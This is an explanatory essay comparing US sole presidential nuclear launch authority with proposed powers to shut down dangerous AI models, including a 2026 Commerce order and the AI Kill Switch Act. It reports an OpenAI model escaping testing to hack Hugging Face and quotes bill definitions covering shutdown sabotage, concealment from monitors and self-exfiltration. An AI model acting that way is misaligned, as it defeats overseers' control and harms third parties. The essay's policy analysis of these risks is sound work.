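# Sole presidential nuclear launch authority as a model for AI emergency powers

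## How a US president orders a nuclear strike

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power specialists call sole authority. The president needs nobody else's consent, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The practice began in August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, and every president since has kept its core. Since 2017 Congress has debated whether a second person should have to agree. In 2026 similar questions arose about who may declare an artificial intelligence (AI) emergency and order a powerful model shut down, and whether one official should be able to do it alone. Nuclear command is a natural place to look for answers because the United States has left an irreversible decision to one person for about eighty years.

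A consultation requirement obliges a decision-maker to ask other people for their views, which the decision-maker may then ignore. A concurrence requirement means that a second person must agree before an order is valid. US law imposes neither requirement on a president ordering a nuclear strike. First use means using nuclear weapons before an adversary does, and the United States has never promised not to do this. Launch under attack means firing missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. Many writers use "launch on warning" to mean much the same thing.

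### From Truman's order to a standing policy

Harry Truman did not formally order the bombing of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, the military head of the project that built the bomb, wrote the strike order of 25 July 1945, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it. Truman assented informally and put nothing in writing. Groves later described the president's part as "one of noninterference". The United States also needed Britain's concurrence, because the two countries had agreed in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 that neither would use the bomb on a third party without the other's consent. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a historical primer from The President and the Bomb, traces how that promise shrank to "prior consultation" by early 1946 and lapsed in 1948. In 1950, Truman told the British prime minister only of a "desire" to keep him informed.

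On 10 August 1945, the president's approval became a requirement for any further use of the atomic bomb. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready to drop in about a week, and George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, replied the same day that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President". Truman told the cabinet that the atomic bombing was to stop because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible", according to the diary of the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace.

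A year later, Congress backed the new practice with physical control of the weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put their production and custody in the hands of the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians appointed by the president. The Act did not specify who could order a strike, but it let the president direct the commission to release weapons to the military for whatever use the president judged "necessary in the interest of national defense". Because the military could not use weapons it did not hold, whoever controlled their custody in effect controlled their use. Custody was the only physical control available, since the bombs of the time had no locks. In July 1948, Truman told Defense Secretary James Forrestal that he did not propose to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one.

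But nobody had yet written the policy down. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked for a formal study, noting that the power to authorize a strike might lie with either the president or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. That September the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and military policy, issued a paper, NSC-30, that reserved the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required".

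Once the policy existed on paper, it mattered less who held the weapons. A procedure that Truman approved in September 1952 allowed the Defense Department to hold weapons but made clear that this gave it no authority to use them. Truman never released more than nine complete weapons to the military. Under Dwight Eisenhower the military took over most of the stockpile, about 90 percent of more than 18,000 weapons by January 1961. Newer bombs had their nuclear cores sealed inside, so civilians could no longer store the cores separately, and planners now expected to need the weapons at short notice. Control came to depend on orders and codes rather than possession. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that coded locks have guarded against unauthorized use since the 1960s. The last gap closed in 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded control device to its submarine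 missiles, according to Knight-Boyle in *All the King’s Weapons*, a 2025 report from the Federation of American Scientists.

The justification for sole authority changed as the weapons did. Truman took the decision away from the generals to make another nuclear attack less likely. Today, according to Knight-Boyle, the prevailing argument is that sole authority lets the United States use the weapons as quickly as possible when it must. This change matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement elsewhere, because a rule meant to restrain people needs different safeguards from one meant to let them act quickly.

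### The launch order, step by step

A US president orders a nuclear strike through a chain of people, not by pressing a red button. Some of these people may advise, some must verify the order, and a few may refuse it. Most of the public account of this chain comes from official handbooks and retired officers, though some details of the codes and crews come from press and think-tank reporting.

Much of the advising happens years before a launch decision. Each president issues or inherits written guidance on what nuclear weapons are to achieve if deterrence fails. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn the guidance into instructions, and planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in Omaha responsible for nuclear forces, match weapons to targets. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict, which requires that an attack be necessary,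 distinguish military targets from civilians, and cause no disproportionate harm to civilians. The approved strikes go into a "black book" that stays near the president at all times. Planners keep revising the strikes. If Russia dismantled missile silos under a treaty, for instance, planners would remove them from the plan.

The sequence begins either on the president's initiative or with an alert. In an alert, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once. The data go to STRATCOM, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars can pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook, describes pairing two sensors that work on different physical principles as a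 way to make the assessment as credible as possible. The commander of NORAD judges whether the warning is valid. The people at this stage must verify the attack and have no say over the response, but they affect whether the president hears of the event, because the call goes up the chain only if their confidence is high enough.

Robert Kehler, a retired general who commanded STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that the emergency conference call normally brings in more and more senior people until, if necessary, the president joins. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander would then brief the options, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would give their views if the president asked for them.

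All of these people are advisers. Advice has been part of the design since at least June 1952, when the National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) covered how a president could best get it before deciding. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the "chain of command". Any adviser may be unreachable in a crisis, and the president may ignore those who can be reached. Kos and Gibbons (2025), in *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how each president since Truman has handled the power, nevertheless see a "de facto requirement to consult", because in practice the conference would have to come before the order. That seems right, but the requirement is weak. A president has to reach a command center to launch anything, so at least one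 officer will hear the order before it takes effect, but the defense secretary may not.

When the president wants to discuss strike options, the officer who runs the Pentagon command center opens a more formal meeting, the nuclear decision conference, to select, transmit and authenticate an order. By then the president will have turned to the "football", a briefcase of about 40 pounds that a military aide carries close by. It holds communications equipment and the black book. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a quick decision, so officials condensed it into a simpler list, which a former aide to Bill Clinton likened to a Denny's breakfast menu. The list may be growing, judging by Pentagon testimony published in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026).

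Instead of choosing a prepared option, the president can wait to see whether the attack lands or ask STRATCOM for a new option. STRATCOM's planners can produce one fairly quickly for a handful of weapons but not for hundreds. Lawyers and planning staff would give the new plan a shortened review before it reached the president.

To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The officers at the command center must use this code to verify that the caller is the president, but the check does not assess whether the strike is a good idea. The code does not unlock any weapon, although people often take the card for "the nuclear codes".

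Those same officers, with the STRATCOM commander, are the people best placed to refuse. Military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. An officer who mistakenly refuses a lawful order faces up to five years' confinement in peacetime and up to death in wartime. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. General John Hyten, another former STRATCOM commander, similarly said that senior officers given an illegal order would offer the president lawful ways to reach the same objective. Officers may refuse an order only if it is illegal. A general who considers a strike lawful but disastrous may say so, but must then pass the order on.

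After that the process is mostly mechanical. The command center converts the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. This can take as little as one minute. Crews in the missile fields and on submarines compare the codes in the message with those on sealed cards kept in locked safes. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm them in flight.

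### Where the two-person rule applies

Under the two-person rule, no one can carry out a critical step alone. Missile crews follow a strict form of it. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers. Both officers in a crew authenticate the message, enter the plan and, at the set time, turn their keys simultaneously, which counts as one "vote" to launch. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

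A launch needs votes from only two of the five missile crews, so the crews have no collective veto. If both officers in three of the crews refused, the other two crews would still launch all 50 missiles. An aircraft can also send the launch command if the underground control centers are out of action. These rules make sense as an answer to what Kos and Gibbons call the "always-never" dilemma: the weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and must never detonate otherwise. The paired keys stop one rogue officer from firing a missile, while the low voting threshold ensures that a valid order still goes through if a few officers refuse or a few crews are lost.

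The crews can verify that a launch order is authentic, but they are in no position to judge it. An officer in an underground capsule has no way of knowing why the president sent the order or whether the United States is under attack. The political scientist Peter Feaver told a Senate hearing in 2017 that officers presume an order arriving through the chain of command is legal.

The president alone decides whether to order a nuclear strike. The President and the Bomb points out that many people wrongly believe the defense secretary must also agree. The mistake is understandable, because the 1952 procedure did send the president's order through the defense secretary. But the secretary only passed the order on and had no power to veto it. The paired keys, sealed cards and matching codes protect the president's decision from interference by subordinates, and none of them requires a second person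 to approve it.

### Who wakes whom

Feaver, who also served on the National Security Council staff, distinguishes launch decisions in which the military wakes up the president from those in which the president wakes up the military. The mechanics are nearly identical, but the two differ greatly in how much time is available and how much explaining the president would have to do.

When the military wakes the president because it has reason to think that missiles are coming, the officers on the line have options ready and want a decision. By some estimates, the president would have less than ten minutes to make one. The danger in this case is that the warning is wrong. If the president launches under attack and the adversary has not fired, the United States has carried out a first use by mistake. Dumbacher stresses that the president may instead "ride out" an attack and retaliate afterwards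 with the forces that survive it, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack.

When the president calls the military about a nuclear strike and no attack has been detected, there is no time pressure. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that a STRATCOM commander who received such a call would first ask the command's own operations center what was going on, then look for an "entering argument", some circumstance extreme enough to explain why the president was talking about nuclear weapons at all. If there was none, the officers' duty would be to ask for more information, bring in other senior officials, and ultimately refuse the order if it was illegal. Kehler could not imagine officers simply complying with an illegal order, though he granted that it was theoretically possible.

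Kehler's prediction about how people would behave deserves weight because he knew those people well. But the pause he describes depends on the officers choosing to take it. The formal steps are the same ones the military would follow under attack, and they are just as fast.

The troubling cases fall in between. Kehler thinks a president is most likely to raise nuclear use during a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear-armed adversary, when there is already a reason to consider it. Greg Weaver, a former official on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, worries little about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day. "What you don't have much protection against," Weaver told Knight-Boyle, "is the president being erratic in a war." A strike is easier to justify legally during a war, and officers at the command center have less reason to wonder why the president is calling. A president who started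 the conversation under no time pressure could therefore meet little resistance.

### The legal basis

Congress has never passed a law giving the president sole power to order a nuclear strike or requiring anyone else to agree, although members have introduced bills to restrict first use. Mary DeRosa and Ashley Nicolas found in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that neither domestic nor international law specifically addresses the authority to use these weapons.

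Sole authority is usually grounded in Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. The Congressional Research Service treats the authority as inherent in that role. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) also cites a statute, 42 U.S.C. 2121(b), which carries forward the language of the 1946 Act and lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons to the Defense Department. That language concerns custody of weapons, and it is a stretch to apply it to their use. Truman's White House did so in November 1950, during the Korean War, when it declared that "by law" only the president could authorize the atomic bomb. *The President and the Bomb* treats that statement as an error and adds that the constitutional argument also came after the practice was in place. John F. Kennedy was more candid in 1962, when he told the Danish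 foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, but that "history had given him this power."

In practice, sole authority rests on executive policy set out in NSC-30, in a Defense Department instruction that is not public, and in periodic restatements, the latest in a 2024 report to Congress. A president could add a consultation requirement by the same means, and the next president could remove it. US policy also prohibits handing the decision to a machine, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took the same position in a 2024 agreement.

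Lawyers disagree most about first use. Hardly anyone doubts that a president may answer a nuclear attack without asking Congress. DeRosa and Nicolas see a strong argument that the president needs authorization from Congress to strike first at a threat that is not yet imminent, though they say the answer might differ if the country were already under conventional attack or in a conventional war. The Congressional Research Service is more permissive and treats the law of armed conflict as the only legal barrier to first use. Even if DeRosa and Nicolas are right, no step in the launch sequence requires anyone to check whether Congress has voted. An officer who thought a vote was necessary would have to tell the president during the call that the order was illegal without one.

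## Who can order an AI system shut down in the United States

The United States has no AI equivalent of NSC-30, the 1948 paper that reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Congress has passed no law on who may order a dangerous model shut down. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless forced two leading models offline with a single letter, relying on a law about exports. Members of Congress have since drafted several bills that would create a specific power to order shutdowns.

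Shutting down an AI system takes two decisions, which different people could make. An emergency finding is an official determination that an AI emergency exists, which unlocks special powers. An emergency order is the action an official then takes, such as slowing, suspending or shutting down a model. The finding depends mostly on technical evidence about what the system has done or could do. The order also depends on who relies on the system and what would break if it stopped, so an official can get the finding right and still order too much. In nuclear command, the NORAD commander's judgment of whether a missile warning is valid resembles a finding, but a president may order a strike without that judgment. Most of the AI bills would legally require a finding before an order.

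### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A week earlier, the White House had issued an executive order inviting developers to show the government such models up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly did not create mandatory licensing, and that Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model.

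At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received Lutnick's letter to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company now needed a license from the Commerce Department before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

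Lutnick did not order a shutdown, but the restriction took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Americans lost access even though the letter did not cover them. So did allied governments, many of which already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

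The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, presented the government's case publicly, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter was sent.

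Anthropic complied and objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the evidence it had received was verbal and that the jailbreak was narrow, consisting essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that recalling a model for such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

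Anthropic later tested its claim that the jailbreak exposed nothing special. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its account names the models and the tasks, so it is much more specific than Sacks's. If it is right, the June order was close to a false alarm.

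#### The legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. These letters let the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, privately impose a license requirement on a single company. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule would require. The bureau had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

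The letter cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that neither fits easily. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, yet Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

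A larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government's best reply may be that a rival could use the model's answers for distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of them. According to the essay, this is unpersuasive because releasing the compiled form of a program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export under the regulations, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

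Rozenshtein is more generous and calls the legal framework "facially plausible", particularly if the government targets dangerous output rather than access in general. He also points out that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. That counts against Lutnick's reading, since the House would have had less reason to pass the bill if the department already held that power.

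#### Who had to agree

Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licenses, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off. Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call from Jassy and said it reflected "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), when he was pressed on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests models.

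Some members of Congress doubted that Lutnick could act so freely. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked him whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same statute requires for controls on emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

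In practice, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held this authority. On 26 June he wrote to Anthropic, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

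Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June, arguing that remote use of a model is not an export. The department lifted the controls a week later.

Lutnick's position in June resembled a president's in nuclear command, although neither Kessler nor Rozenshtein draws the comparison. One official made the finding, issued the order and decided when to end it, and no one outside his department had a veto. But the differences matter as much. Lutnick answered to a president who could overrule him, a court could have struck down the order, and he was able to reverse it within three weeks. A missile alert also draws on two kinds of sensor, whereas the alarm about Fable 5 began with a report from one company that had a financial stake in the model's developer. The public cannot tell how thoroughly anyone in government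 checked that alarm before the letter went out.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. A kill switch here is the technical and legal means to stop an AI system quickly. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Commerce Department's recent "awkward" reliance on export law and to a breach that July in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

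The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to order a shutdown to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The company operating the system must also offer it to outside customers and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. It is unclear whether that phrase means the particular model or all of a company's large models together. The narrower reading would exclude a model as new as Fable 5 was in June, because it had earned nothing the year before. The secretary could close this gap when updating both definitions by rule, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after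 that.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. These abilities would extend only to copies that the company controls. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme that starts with slowing a model or disabling one of its capabilities, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

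#### The finding and the order

The emergency clause keeps the finding and the order apart. The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill counts four kinds of event, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
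- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting monitoring and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

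Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm. The fourth is very broad. A customer-service agent that found an unapproved shortcut to closing tickets would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal, and the bill sets no minimum severity for the finding. The safeguard is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

The words "has occurred", however, limit the secretary's emergency power. Even with good evidence that a model was about to help cause a disaster, the secretary could not order it shut down if it had not yet resisted, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the emergency clause is narrower than that. The phrase "credible risk" appears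 only in the part of the bill about the capabilities companies must maintain.

For the same reason, the bill probably would not have authorized the June order that its sponsors cite. The reported jailbreak came from researchers probing the model, nobody had shown that it caused damage, and the model was doing what a user asked. The bill also doesn't limit the use of export law, so a commerce secretary could send the same letter again.

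The secretary must make the finding "in consultation with" the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. The secretary does not need their agreement, though a change of a few words would make it mandatory. After determining that an incident occurred, the secretary can choose between slowing a model and shutting it down without consulting anyone further. This is odd, because the commerce department would presumably know something about which businesses depend on the model.

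#### After the order

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. The secretary then verifies compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the petition does not suspend the order. The same secretary has five days to rule on it. If the secretary fails to rule, the bill treats the petition as denied. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore have its model switched off for a week without receiving an answer. To get an independent decision, it must file in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not pause the order during the appeal, and the order has no expiry date.

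The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has called for mandatory disclosure, access to courts and congressional overrides whenever the government restricts a model. The Kill Switch Act provides access to courts and some of the disclosure. Congress could overturn an order only by passing a new law.

After notice and a hearing, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would total $500 million, the annual revenue that brings a company under the bill. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue. But the bill does not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed during an emergency could apparently avoid a fine by repairing it in that time.

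#### The exclusion for testing

None of this applies to events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because developers routinely provoke bad behavior in tests, and they would test less if doing so could trigger a federal shutdown order.

The Hugging Face breach is a hard case for the bill's testing exclusion because the OpenAI model was being tested when it broke out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the secretary could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the model got into another company's systems. OpenAI could answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. The secretary's reading fits the sponsors' stated purpose better, but officials would have to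 decide during an emergency, knowing that a court might later disagree.

Narrower wording would remove most of the doubt. The original FRONTIER Act, which other House members introduced on the same day, also exempts some testing from its list of reportable incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that bill, says the exemption covers a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit deception. The exemption would not naturally cover a model that escapes the test into someone else's network.

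### Who would decide under the rival bills

Three other proposals would put the power in the Commerce Department, where Lutnick used it in June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. All three would create a new regulator inside the department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who could block a model | On what basis | Status in early December 2026 |
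|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | A covered incident has occurred | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce (July version) | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | July version sent to committee; revised version from Rep. Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval, no release | New Senate bill from Sen. Adam Schiff |
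| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of commerce | Release looks unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft in the House |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The July version would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage (BillTrack50, 2026). The Kill Switch Act has much lower thresholds, but the harm must already have happened, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would have let the secretary act on a forecast. Acting on a forecast makes it less likely that the secretary fails to respond to a real emergency, but it leaves more room for error because a forecast is harder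 to check than an event. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. It is the least prescriptive of the three Commerce bills and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Licensing lets the government stop a new model by withholding approval, without declaring an emergency. If the regulator is slow or undecided, the model stays unreleased, whereas under the Kill Switch Act a model keeps running if the secretary cannot decide.

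Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release, and could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the secretary would hold the emergency power without most of the testing system meant to inform its use, much as Lutnick did in June.

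Anthropic, which had asked for a statutory process in June, has circulated its own draft bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The June order partly supports his objection, because Lutnick blocked two models without publicly showing a risk near that size. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, he could not have blocked them under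 its draft.

If Congress passed the Kill Switch Act alongside one of the Commerce bills, two cabinet secretaries could have overlapping powers over the same model. The Kill Switch Act has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary before finding that an incident had occurred, but could then shut down a model that the Commerce Department had just approved.

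None of the four proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Senator John Kennedy was planning a separate kill switch bill that month, also with no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department still claims the power it used in June. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review.

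## The case for one decision-maker

On 14 November 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked three witnesses whether one person should be able to start a nuclear war. Their testimony contains most of the public arguments for sole authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither that committee nor its House counterpart had held a hearing on the subject since 1976.

### The 2017 hearing

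Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opened the hearing published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) by saying that members of both parties had questions about the president's powers over war, nuclear weapons and treaties. Ben Cardin, the senior Democrat, said voters kept asking at his town halls whether the president could really order a nuclear attack without any controls. Donald Trump had promised North Korea "fire and fury" in August 2017 and had also threatened to "totally destroy" it. Chris Murphy, another Democrat, said senators feared a president "so unstable" that he might order a strike wildly at odds with the national interest.

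Nobody argued that a president should need permission to answer a nuclear attack. Corker worried that a procedure built for that emergency gives the president the same power when no one is attacking. Cardin thought a nuclear war would now most likely grow out of a conflict with a smaller power such as North Korea, and would therefore leave time to consult Congress.

Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, urged caution about any change. He said Russia could still launch a massive attack at short notice, and the United States had to deter that capability whatever Russia currently intended. He also worried that conflicting signals from Washington could confuse or paralyze the crews "at a critical moment".

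Several senators questioned Kehler's assurance that the military "does not blindly follow orders". He told Cardin that he would have refused a first strike that failed the legal test of proportionality. Ron Johnson, a Republican, asked what would happen after a commander told the president he was not ready to proceed. "I do not know exactly," Kehler replied. Brian McKeon, a former acting undersecretary of defense, suggested the president would tell the defense secretary to order the commander to comply, and could then replace either of them. McKeon said this would be a constitutional crisis.

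In his written testimony, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, McKeon (2017) called the president's sole control of the weapons "as it should be in a republic". But he also argued that the president would need a vote of Congress before starting a war with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. He told Murphy that North Korea's mere possession of a nuclear weapon would not count as an imminent attack. On his reading, the president alone controls the weapons but cannot lawfully start most of the wars in which a first use is likely without Congress's approval.

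In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the third witness, Feaver (2017), welcomed a review of the system but warned against "legislating any particular fix". He described a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find shortcuts that the commanders don't know about. He preferred to give the president more time to decide, for example with better missile defenses and communications that could reach every adviser in a crisis.

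Tom Udall, a Democrat, pointed out that the two-person rule covers everyone in the nuclear chain of command except the president, and asked whether the vice president should have to approve a first strike. McKeon answered that "hard cases make bad law" and that he did not want rules based on distrust of one president to bind later ones. Jeanne Shaheen, also a Democrat, asked whether any policy could limit the president without weakening deterrence. McKeon said he had tried to think of one and struggled. Feaver thought it worth studying rules that applied only when there was plenty of time. Kehler doubted that anyone could list all the scenarios in advance.

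Ed Markey, who had asked for the hearing, was not persuaded. His bill, which had 13 Senate cosponsors, would have barred the first use of nuclear weapons without authorization from Congress. He objected to "trusting the generals to be a check on the President" when the president had appointed most of the people who would have to resist him.

No witness recommended changing the president's authority by law, and Congress did not change it. Markey and his House partner, Ted Lieu, reintroduced their bill in 2019 and 2021.

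### The always/never dilemma

Feaver built his testimony around the always/never dilemma and explained why each half matters. If an adversary believes a clever first strike could leave the US arsenal unusable, it has a reason to strike early in a crisis, so the weapons must always work when ordered. They must never be used otherwise, because a single accidental or unauthorized detonation could set off a nuclear war. The system has to guard against both failures, but a measure that helps with one can make the other worse.

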